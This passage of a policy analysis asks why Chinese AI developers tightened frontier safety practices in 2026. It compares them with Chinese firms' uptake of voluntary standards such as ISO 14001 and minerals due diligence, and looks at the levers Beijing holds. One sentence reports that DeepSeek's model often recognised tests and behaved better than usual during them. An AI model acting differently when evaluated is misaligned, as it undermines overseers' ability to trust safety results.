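DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The two published the first version, a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from the most advanced models, in July 2025, AI Frontiers reports. They also applied it to Chinese and foreign models, using test software from Britain's AI Security Institute. That study covered about 20 models and reached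 conclusions similar to those of Western researchers, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chinese developers therefore had suitable domestic methods available more than a year before most of them changed their practice.

### What could have caused the change?

Five explanations are plausible: more capable models and the incidents that come with them, Chinese policy, European enforcement, foreign customers, and investors. The main events of 2026 outside the companies' safety teams were these:

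- January: Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong at a market value of $7 billion. It later announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai, according to CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models.
- June: Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).
- July: Chinese authorities had begun work on a safety benchmark for AI models, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.
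- August: The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect. In the same month, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk monitor.
- September: Beijing issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. DeepSeek reportedly hired underwriters for a Shanghai listing.
- Late September: Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as described by Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.
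- October: DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's count on 9 October.

The wish to reassure investors explains the fewest cases. It fits the timing at DeepSeek, which prepared to sell shares in September, raised money in October and published its evaluation and policy soon afterwards. A company raising money has good reason to show that it manages its risks. But this explanation fits Tencent and Alibaba less well, because they have been listed for years, and Zhipu staged its release eight months after its listing. There is also no direct evidence that investors asked any of these companies for safety measures.

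Foreign customers are not a convincing explanation on their own either. Their importance has grown gradually, while the change came within about three months. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad and signed both pledges, so it should have been among the first to respond. But Thorbecke doesn't include it among the companies that have become more serious about safety, though a columnist's list may be incomplete. ByteDance did set up a safety department, even though its assistant Doubao mainly serves people in China.

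European enforcement is a better explanation for DeepSeek than for the other developers. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek notes that people use both "frontier risk" and "systemic risk" for the dangers it has in mind, and it chooses "systemic risk", the term in EU law. Its four risk areas closely match those in the EU code. The evaluator it hired, Concordia AI, was one of 20 organisations the EU's AI Office had picked for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

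This could be a company preparing to deal with European regulators, or one copying the best documents available, some of them Chinese texts that already draw on Western practice. European law doesn't obviously explain why Moonshot weakened its models' hacking abilities in October while other companies made different changes or none.

Chinese policy has the advantage of reaching every company. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so a change in official priorities should change what they do. Thorbecke points to the new framework's section on loss of control and to official plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. DeepSeek also chose a "science and technology ethics committee" to run its policy, using a term from Chinese rather than European regulation.

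But official concern was not new. An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law promised stronger monitoring and evaluation of AI risks, according to AI Safety in China. The previous governance framework, from September 2025, covered loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. Alibaba was among the companies that contributed to it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If such documents were enough to change companies' behaviour, that behaviour should have changed sooner. According to Chen, the benchmark announced in July 2026 was meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Those problems would not lead a company to withhold its model weights.

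Beijing may also have influenced release decisions through export controls. It had introduced new controls on AI by late October, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight release. A developer that expects the state to restrict what it publishes abroad has reason to set up its own approval process first.

More capable models are probably the best explanation for what the developers changed. Tencent and Moonshot both limited hacking abilities, and Zhipu became more cautious with the successor to the model that had caused a stir in June. Chinese developers had also watched American ones become more cautious. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has referred to delayed releases in the United States and to warnings from the heads of American labs. According to the newsletter Inferential Gap, they strongly influenced his thinking about safety. In November OpenAI said it had paused some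 internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model, 刘 reports. Those two announcements came too late to explain what Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent did, but they may have made DeepSeek's policy easier to defend in China.

But capability doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek wrote the most elaborate policy, since its tested model was behind its competitors' models in every dangerous area. The company may have been planning for stronger models, or responding to something else, such as its share sale or European law.

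Bad publicity from SemiAnalysis's count can't have caused Zhipu's staged release, which came a month before it. It probably didn't cause Tencent's card either, since 81 pages with outside evaluations would be hard to produce in four weeks. The timing can't separate the effects of capability, Chinese policy and European enforcement, because all three pressures rose between June and September. The pressures are also connected, because officials in Beijing and Brussels were reacting to the same models as the companies. The best guess is that stronger models and Chinese policy moved the group as a whole, while European law and the coming share sale shaped what DeepSeek published.

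These pressures applied whether or not a company had signed a pledge. Moonshot weakened its model's hacking abilities even though it had signed neither the AIIA pledge nor the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Tencent went well beyond the AIIA text without joining the Seoul commitments.

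## Why did Chinese firms join voluntary standards in other industries?

Chinese AI developers have been signing safety pledges for only two and a half years, which is too short to show what draws them in. Chinese companies in other industries, including manufacturing and metal refining, have been joining voluntary standards from abroad since the late 1990s, and researchers have studied which companies joined, what they gained and whether they kept their promises. Foreign customers seem to have mattered most. Companies joined when customers they wanted to keep asked them to, and how well they complied depended a good deal on whether those customers checked.

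### Environmental certificates

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. To be certified, a factory must write an environmental policy, identify which of its activities harm the environment, set targets and review its progress. It must also pay an outside auditor to confirm that this management system exists and works. The standard sets no pollution limits, so two certified factories can pollute very different amounts. The Seoul commitments are similar in that each developer chooses its own thresholds.

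No law obliges a Chinese factory to hold the certificate. Even so, China had more certified companies than any other country by 2020, according to Zhang, Zhang and Cao (2020), in *Is ISO14001 certification of the corporate effective?*

Exports explain much of why Chinese firms joined voluntary standards. Christmann and Taylor (2001), in *Globalization and the Environment*, surveyed firms in China and found that they regulated their own environmental conduct more if they had multinational owners, had multinational customers or exported to developed countries. A survey can't easily show whether these foreign ties led to the self-regulation, because a well-run factory may also find it easier to attract foreign customers.

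Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 if firms in the country's main export markets had already adopted it. So where a country exports matters, as well as how much. A factory selling to a market where few companies hold the certificate has little reason to get one.

*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013) used data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009 and found that export and investment ties led firms to seek certification only where domestic regulation was poor. This makes sense if buyers use certificates as a substitute for trust in the local authorities, because a buyer who already trusts a country's inspectors learns little from a private certificate.

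*Diffusion of ISO 14001 environmental management systems in China* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2011) compared certification across Chinese provinces from 2004 to 2008. The main influence was signalling to foreign customers and local communities, while foreign investors had no significant effect. This is compatible with the finding that multinational ownership matters, because the two studies measured different things. A foreign owner can improve a factory's conduct without a certificate by sending in its own staff, which a customer on another continent usually can't do.

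The certificate also seems to bring in business. Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers*, studied ISO 9000, the equivalent standard for quality management, in 140 countries from 1994 to 2004, and found that countries with more certification exported more to their trading partners. For ISO 14001, the best evidence on individual firms comes from Ecuador, where Blyde (2025) found that certified firms were more likely to become exporters. Certification did not increase how much they exported or how fast their exports grew, presumably because foreign customers judged firms on other things once they had started buying from them.

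Political scientists call such a programme a "green club". According to Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, its members share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. A factory that doesn't join misses out on that reputation, but it breaks no law and can still sell at home or to foreign buyers who don't ask for a certificate.

### Compliance on paper

A certificate is only useful as evidence if the factory keeps following the standard after the auditor has left. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, found that some ISO-certified firms in China built the standard into their daily work, while others did just enough to keep the certificate. How far firms chose to comply depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose.

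A little arithmetic shows why all three conditions matter. Let k be the money a firm saves by complying only on paper, q the chance that its customer finds out, and L the firm's loss if that happens. Real compliance pays only if

q × L > k.

Suppose, for illustration, that losing a customer would cost a factory five times what it saves by complying only on paper. The factory will comply properly only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above one in five. Inspections won't change its behaviour if the customer doesn't care what they find. A customer who cares a great deal but never checks will have no effect either.

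*Does the selection of ISO 14001 registrars matter?* (2004), a study of 106 facilities in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, found that facilities with higher-quality registrars (auditors) conformed to the standard only slightly better. Joint ventures and foreign-owned firms conformed somewhat better than state-owned ones. The audited firm chooses and pays the registrar, which gives the registrar a reason not to be too strict.

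Certification can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues studied listed Chinese companies in heavily polluting industries from 2010 to 2017 and found that certification improved their environmental performance. The effect was larger where government regulation, competition and media scrutiny were stronger. Companies' own environmental disclosures did not strengthen the effect, which suggests that published safety reports may not be enough on their own. In the United States, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government rules.

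However, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulation is. A voluntary standard that works in one country may therefore do little in another.

### One chamber of commerce, two sets of guidelines

The minerals trade is a closer parallel to the AIIA, because a Chinese industry body with government backing wrote the rules. The China Chamber of Commerce of Metals, Minerals and Chemicals Importers and Exporters, which the Ministry of Commerce supervises, has issued two voluntary guides for Chinese companies. The companies have treated the two guides very differently.

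One is a guide to social responsibility in overseas mining. Its 57 indicators cover topics including labour, human rights, the environment and community development. The ministry and the German development agency GIZ helped to draft it, according to the campaign group Global Witness, which called the guide "progressive and practical" and urged rigorous implementation. But the chamber has tested its assessment scheme on only one company, and the guide has not spread much further, according to *ESG Standards and Practices of Chinese Companies in Critical Minerals Supply Chains* (2026), a study by the Canadian think tank IISD.

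The other guide covers due diligence, the checks a company makes on where its minerals come from and whether the trade in them funds armed conflict or serious human rights abuses. The chamber wrote it with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2015 and revised it in 2022. By June 2024, a year after the guide's assessment programme opened, 65 Chinese companies had joined it.

The London Metal Exchange was the main reason Chinese refiners joined. It keeps a list of metal brands that sellers may deliver to settle its contracts. A refiner can sell unlisted metal privately, but a listing is valuable. In 2019 the exchange adopted a policy giving brands of seven metals, including copper, nickel and cobalt, until the end of 2023 to have due-diligence systems in line with OECD guidance and pass an outside assessment. It can suspend or delist brands that fail to comply, though it is unclear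 how many it has removed.

In July 2022 the exchange conditionally approved the revised Chinese guide as one way to meet its rules. It was the first standard it approved from an institution outside the OECD. Fifty-six companies with listed brands then chose the guide, more than chose any of the other eight standards the exchange recognises. IISD reports that the companies applying to the chamber's programme are still mainly those with listed brands.

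The exchange lowered p0, the term used earlier for a firm's chance of getting the benefit without making the commitment. Until the deadline, a refiner could keep its listing without an assessment, but after that it could expect to lose the listing. A company that ignored the overseas mining guide lost no comparable benefit.

This comparison is about the closest thing to an experiment on this subject, since the same chamber wrote both guides for overlapping groups of companies. But the overseas mining guide is also harder to follow. It covers many more subjects, including relations with local communities, which Chinese companies struggle with. Some would probably not have adopted it even if an exchange had demanded it.

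Individual buyers also applied pressure. IISD found that Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Ford write audits of suppliers' environmental and social conduct into their orders. Among Chinese nickel processors in Indonesia, only those that export to Europe and America volunteer for independent audits. Those that sell to Chinese steelmakers feel much less pressure. These findings come from interviews in 2025, including 11 with mineral operators whom the researchers picked partly because they were willing to talk. Companies with something to hide are less likely to agree to an interview, so compliance may be worse than the interviews suggest.

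The assessments have limits too. They cover conflict and serious human rights abuse, as OECD guidance requires, but not the wider environmental and social risks that the Chinese guide also describes, so a company can pass while its mines or smelters harm people nearby. The exchange has checked that the wording matches the OECD's but has not yet finished reviewing how the chamber trains auditors, controls their work and handles complaints. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) counted 326 allegations of abuse linked to Chinese companies' overseas investments in minerals for the energy transition. These are only allegations, and many are presumably against companies that never joined the programme. They can't show whether the assessments work, but they do show that the number of firms in a scheme is a poor measure of an industry's conduct.

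Companies complained to IISD about two problems that AI developers would recognise. Some foreign buyers don't accept the Chinese assessment and demand another audit under a standard they know, so the company pays twice. Audits also require details of suppliers, production and technology, and companies worry that sending this data abroad could break China's 2021 Data Security Law.

### Sustainability reports and the stock exchanges

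The pressure on listed companies to publish sustainability reports came from Chinese regulators instead of foreign customers. Hong Kong's exchange began with voluntary recommendations in 2013. In 2019 it moved to "comply or explain", under which a company must disclose the information or explain why it hasn't. In 2024 the three mainland exchanges issued rules that require certain companies, mainly members of the big share indices and those listed both at home and abroad, to publish reports from 2026.

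According to China Association for Public Companies figures cited by IISD, 389 of the 412 companies covered by these rules (94%) published a report in 2024, two years before the first compulsory reports were due. Firms will evidently do voluntarily what they expect to become compulsory, at least when that only means publishing a report. But these are among China's largest companies, and many had been reporting before the rules appeared. In a separate sample of 133 listed mining companies, about 72% reported in 2024.

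State ownership seems to help with reporting as well. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies has issued guidance on social responsibility since 2008, and research that IISD reviews finds state-owned firms relatively advanced in disclosure. The 2004 study of factory audits found that state-owned firms conformed to ISO 14001 somewhat less than foreign-owned firms did. The two findings are about 20 years apart and measure different things, but they suggest the state can more easily get companies to report than change how their factories operate.

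### What carries over to AI?

Five mechanisms in these cases could also work on AI developers: pressure from buyers, a Chinese version of a foreign rule, outside audits, reputation and state backing.

Pressure from buyers has the strongest record of bringing Chinese firms into voluntary standards, but AI developers are less exposed to it than metal refiners are. A refiner sells to a limited number of large customers, each of which can end its contract. Customers who pay for access to a hosted model could also make demands of its developer, but people who download open weights have no contract to end. Buyer pressure would also depend on whether foreign users care enough about safety to make demands.

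Open weights are easier to inspect than a factory because outsiders don't need the owner's permission. Anyone with enough computing power can test a published model for dangerous abilities, and American government evaluators already do. For a developer that complies only on paper, the chance of discovery q can therefore be quite high while the loss L stays near zero. For hosted models the reverse is often true, because the developer has customers to lose but controls what outsiders can inspect.

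An equivalent of the London Metal Exchange for AI would help, because a gatekeeper can set one rule for a whole market. The closest candidates are probably cloud marketplaces and the websites that host downloadable models. They could refuse to list frontier models that lack published safety results. But a developer could put the weights on its own site, and users could pass on copies, so a refusal would hurt the developer less than losing a listing on the exchange would hurt a metal producer.

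The politics also differ. Volkswagen asks its suppliers for audits because it wants to keep buying from them, and it needs Chinese refiners, who on average process about 70% of the world's supply of the main critical minerals. The US government mostly wants its agencies and contractors to stop using Chinese AI. A developer that meets a foreign safety standard could still lose the sale because it is Chinese, so the commitment is worth less to it than a due-diligence assessment is to a refiner.

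A Chinese version of a foreign rule can make joining easier. The minerals chamber worked with the OECD and kept the most demanding part of the OECD's guidance, the checks on conflict and serious abuse, as a minimum requirement. That allowed the exchange to accept the Chinese text in place of a foreign one. The AIIA commitments leave out Seoul's thresholds, so a foreign institution could not treat them as equivalent to Seoul's. The risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a better candidate because it contains red lines.

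However, the minerals guide's Chinese origin was not enough to attract companies. Its first edition appeared eight years before the exchange's deadline. A domestic text makes it more comfortable for companies to respond to pressure, but they still need to be pressured.

AI auditors have a harder job than auditors in mining or manufacturing. Minerals auditors can work from detailed OECD guidance on which risks to look for and how a company should respond. AI developers and evaluators have no comparable agreement about which abilities are too dangerous to release, or how to measure them. International bodies have published a management standard for AI, but like ISO 14001 it mainly covers a company's procedures, so a certified developer could still release a dangerous model.

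AI models also change faster than factories. A smelter may run the same process for years, while the main Chinese developers release new models many times a year. If a new version is more capable, an evaluation of the previous one is of little use in judging it. Factory managers can tidy up before an inspection, and a model that recognises a test, as DeepSeek's often did, can likewise behave better than usual without anyone telling it to.

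Partial compliance may also be less useful in AI. A factory that follows half of an environmental standard probably still pollutes less, but if a developer follows its release policy for nine models and ignores it for the tenth, the tenth may cause all the harm.

Reputation has a weaker record than the other mechanisms. Buhmann, in *Chinese Human Rights Guidance on Minerals Sourcing*, interprets the chamber's two guides as part of a Chinese effort to build soft power after foreign criticism of the country's business in Africa. That may explain why a government-linked body wrote them, but it gives individual companies little reason to follow them. If the guides improve China's image, companies that ignore them benefit as much as companies that comply. ISO 14001 works partly by improving a firm's own reputation, which other firms can't share, but factories needed a certificate that customers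 recognised before good conduct helped them win business.

Beijing had only modest influence over Chinese mining companies abroad. Its ministries issued voluntary guidelines for their conduct there, and IISD attributes the companies' growing use of international standards mainly to markets and customers. Beijing has more power over AI developers, whose staff, computers and largest user base are mostly in China. The stock exchange rules may therefore be a better precedent for AI developers, and they suggest that Chinese companies will act early on a voluntary request if they expect a binding rule.

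## What can Beijing offer developers that make safety commitments?

Chinese officials decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public, which start-ups receive state investment and, since October 2026, which transfers of AI technology abroad a company must register. They could reward safety commitments more easily than any foreign government or customer, but no published document appears to make any of these decisions depend on a commitment. A company that signs might gain goodwill and early knowledge of coming rules, though neither is guaranteed.

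### Who has power over the companies

Lee divides the main authorities into those that put control first and those that put speed first, but admits the division is imperfect. The first group includes the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of AI-generated media.

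The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are on the speed side. Both are central to "AI+", a government initiative that aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The two sides overlap. MIIT helped issue the labelling rules, for example, and every authority answers to the same Party leadership.

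The domestic safety pledges come from the side of government that favors speed. MIIT oversees CAICT, and CAICT leads the safety work of the AIIA, whose members include the companies. The ministry can therefore convey what it wants to companies without a formal order. CAICT drafts a text, the alliance invites companies to sign it, and CAICT asks the signatories to report what they have done. Neither CAICT nor the AIIA is a regulator, but Singer argues that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely.

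### What officials could give or withhold

Political protection may matter most to the companies, though it is the hardest benefit to observe. Lee finds that developers worry more about breaking rules, especially rules on politically sensitive content, than about distant catastrophes, because a violation can endanger their future business. A company that has cooperated on safety might hope for gentler treatment when one of its models embarrasses officials.

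No public document promises developers rewards for making safety commitments, and there is little evidence that Beijing gives them. According to Singer, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report within weeks of DeepSeek signing the AIIA commitments. But the company was releasing some of the world's best open-weight models at the time, which explains the invitation better.

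Moonshot's experience suggests that companies can stay out of the pledge without suffering for it. Moonshot had signed neither pledge, but officials let it publish one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. It launched the model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. The next day, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (CNAS, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

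Faster registration would be a more definite reward. A company generally has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Delays could cost a start-up months of revenue, and the CAC could easily limit a fast track to signatories. But no published rule creates a fast track, and the CAC would be rewarding a promise that companies had made through another ministry's think tank.

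A seat on a domestic standards committee is valuable because it lets a company argue for standards it already meets. In December 2024 MIIT set up a 41-member technical committee on AI standards, whose work covers testing, large models and AI risk. Its members include people from Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and the three big telecoms operators, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024).

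All five technology companies that MLex names also signed the AIIA commitments. But news of the committee appeared on 16 December, eight days before they signed, which suggests that their places on it were not a reward for signing. MIIT might have chosen companies that it expected to cooperate. More likely, the five are on both lists because they are among China's largest technology companies. MLex mentions no link to safety pledges in its summary.

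State money is plentiful. Singer mentions an $8.2 billion government AI investment fund. Local governments offer funding and rent cuts to attract AI businesses, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Neither source mentions a safety condition. The central government could add one to its fund, but cities competing for AI companies have little reason to reject those that haven't signed a safety pledge.

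Lawfare argues that American export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources, and so more willing to follow the state's priorities. If so, the controls have increased Beijing's bargaining power over safety as well. But state money would be a weak incentive for founders who refuse it because they want to expand abroad.

Computing power would appeal to more developers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips, and the US rule of November 2026 is cutting off their access to these chips through foreign data centres. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

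Officials could reserve time in state-backed computing centres for safety tests. This would reduce the cost of keeping a commitment instead of only increasing the reward. The reserved time would also be hard to misuse if the centres' staff ran the tests. No published scheme seems to offer this.

Public contracts would matter to Zhipu, which sells to public bodies, but hardly at all to MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. Government buyers have their own reasons to care about safety, because they want to run models offline on classified data. They could ask for published test results before buying. But no known procurement rule favours signatories of the AIIA commitments.

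### Early knowledge of coming rules

The best-documented reason to sign early is that Chinese pledges sometimes turn into law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a joint pledge on self-discipline. According to Singer, these became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms (software that chooses which posts and videos people see) and deepfakes. The rules took effect in 2022 and 2023. Singer doesn't trace clauses from the pledge into the rules, so it is unclear how much of the final wording came from the companies.

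Starting early saves a company money only if a law is likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a safety team and testing procedures costs 10 if done gradually, or 15 if done in a hurry after a law appears. If the chance of a law is r, waiting costs 15 × r on average, so starting early is cheaper when r is above two-thirds.

A company can get this head start without signing, because the text of the commitments is public. Signing adds a benefit only if it gives the company influence over the rules or information about them. Signatories that reported to CAICT on their safety work presumably learned something about what officials wanted, while officials learned what companies could do. A signatory gains most if the eventual rule matches its own methods. If the company only persuades officials to soften the rule for everyone, competitors that didn't sign gain just as much.

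Until recently, companies had good reason to doubt that a law on frontier safety was coming soon. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also slowed down after issuing its rules on generative AI. The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 but created no new binding obligations for developers, *AI Safety in China* notes.

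A law now looks more likely. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an NDRC official described planned laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The official also described safety standards for the full life cycle of AI systems, from development to deployment. AiSeek's report is a machine-made digest of news reports, but Thorbecke's column also mentions plans for a full-life-cycle law. AiSeek names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies likely to be subject to the new rules, but gives no timetable.

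Some Chinese lawyers want the law to go much further. Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of one model AI law, has proposed letting the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Zhou wants strict conditions on this power, and concedes that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether a comprehensive law is needed. If Beijing adopted the idea, developers would have a strong reason to set their own thresholds first, because most would prefer to stop work under a procedure they had written themselves.

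### What officials currently mean by safety

An early start helps only if a company prepares for the right rules, and China's official documents emphasise different risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, is the most relevant to frontier AI. TC260, a national standards committee that the CAC supervises, issued it as guidance with no legal force of its own. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, cited in The News International, says the new edition covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable. Lee says it also recognises loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

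The framework's 2025 edition already included loss of control and called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A developer could reasonably read the framework as a sign of what future standards will contain, although standards have lagged behind it. China's first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

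CAICT treated loss of control as less urgent than the framework did. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they happen often but do limited harm. It rated loss of control as medium to low, since it considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

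That ranking is ten months older than Framework 3.0, and models improved considerably in between, so CAICT may have changed its view. In its January 2026 report, CAICT had already advised companies to decide how much frontier risk they would accept.

MIIT's planned safety benchmark, announced in July 2026, also emphasises everyday problems. Chen reports that it will cover 31 specific risks under six headings: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will try to get round models' safeguards, which matters for frontier safety too, but none of the headings refers directly to dangerous abilities or loss of control.

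The benchmark gives companies a small opportunity, because those that help design it will know what it measures before their competitors do. The MIIT-led research centre building it invited companies and experts to take part, and said the benchmark should help industry comply with rules. According to Chen, the centre published the invitation on a Monday with a deadline of Tuesday. If that meant the next day, companies that already had contacts at the centre had a large advantage. Chen doesn't mention the AIIA commitments as a condition for taking part.

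### Permission to publish models abroad

Permission to export advanced models is the newest benefit Beijing can offer developers, and possibly the strongest. According to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), officials met AI companies in July 2026 to discuss restricting exports of these models, including open-weight ones. They also discussed limiting funding for AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

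On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries followed with a milder proposal to add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Licensing for open-source exports would be simpler than for other restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the consultation ran until 15 November.

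Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives the details from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", the most sensitive kind, and restrict those trained on "important data". For large models, the post also gave three numerical thresholds:

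- more than 10²⁶ operations used in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten models in the world

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the second threshold. The first is harder to reach. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at once and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the first threshold. It could still fall under the controls if it ranked among the world's ten best.

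All three thresholds measure size or general capability. Some Chinese scholars want rules that depend more directly on danger. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers in May 2026. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. That ban would give legal force to the kind of red line that the AIIA commitments leave out.

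Permission to publish model weights is valuable to the companies, even though they don't need it to offer hosted access. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company changed its mind about open weights after DeepSeek's success showed that they could bring fame and, later, paying customers. Li also thought that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API unless the company was open. Officials could decide company by company, so they could in principle reserve quick approval for developers that test their models and publish the results.

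The first approvals don't suggest that Beijing is rewarding safety commitments. Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained rights to release open-source models and license them overseas. Both had signed the AIIA commitments, but so had Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, which the announcement did not list as approved. The announcement came six days after the proposal, which left too little time for thorough safety tests unless officials had begun earlier. DeepSeek published its outside evaluation and its release policy only after it had registered.

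The controls may still have influenced that policy. DeepSeek approves hosted use and the publication of weights separately, and the export rules make the same distinction. But a developer could have good technical reasons to approve them separately even without those rules.

Beijing also has reasons not to block open-weight releases too often. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China compensate for its shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to models whose weights they can inspect. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* suggests that foreigners who build on Alibaba's Qwen might buy more Chinese cloud services. Companies may therefore doubt that officials would block a popular model because its developer neglected a safety pledge.

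### Is a pledge backed by the state voluntary?

Singer describes the AIIA commitments as industry self-regulation, but stresses that Chinese companies have much closer ties to government than Western ones. A company invited by a body under MIIT's guidance may not feel free to decline. The July talks also showed how quickly officials could turn from consulting companies to discussing criminal offences.

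Some evidence suggests that companies have a choice. Moonshot didn't sign and faced no visible penalty, and the same is true of nearly all the alliance's members. But many of those members don't develop large models, so their absence is weak evidence of how freely the leading developers can refuse. Alibaba, given its size and exposure to regulators, was probably more or less expected to sign.

Whether companies keep a promise depends more on what happens after they make it than on how freely they made it. The ISO 14001 studies suggest that companies comply properly when someone checks and when they have something to lose. MIIT has great power over the companies, so they could lose a lot if it cared whether they complied. But CAICT has relied largely on signatories' own descriptions of their practices, so it is fairly easy to comply only on paper. Regular outside tests would probably improve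 compliance more than another round of signatures.

State backing creates a different problem for foreigners who want to rely on the pledge. If companies keep their promises mainly because Beijing wants them to, they may stop when Beijing's priorities change.

### Growth, content control and frontier safety

Lee argues that Chinese leaders care most about the Party's control over information and society, and about spreading AI quickly through the economy. Those priorities are the main reason to doubt how much Beijing will do for frontier safety. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. It began with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic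 technology, but not slower development.

This affects how companies use their limited safety staff. CAICT itself observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and models' malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A developer that fails a political test can lose its business in China. Lee thinks distant catastrophic risks are hard to prioritise under those conditions, and finds that the Chinese researchers and officials working on them have far less institutional power than the security and industrial authorities.

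Wagner is more optimistic, seeing more common ground than people might assume between the Chinese government's concerns and those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal to slow frontier development worldwide as "fearmongering". But Amodei had also called for keeping democracies ahead of autocracies and for continued chip controls, so Beijing had reasons to reject the plan regardless of its view of the risks. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says regulators shifted their focus in 2026 from the content AI generates to the actions it takes, though she doubts that either government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

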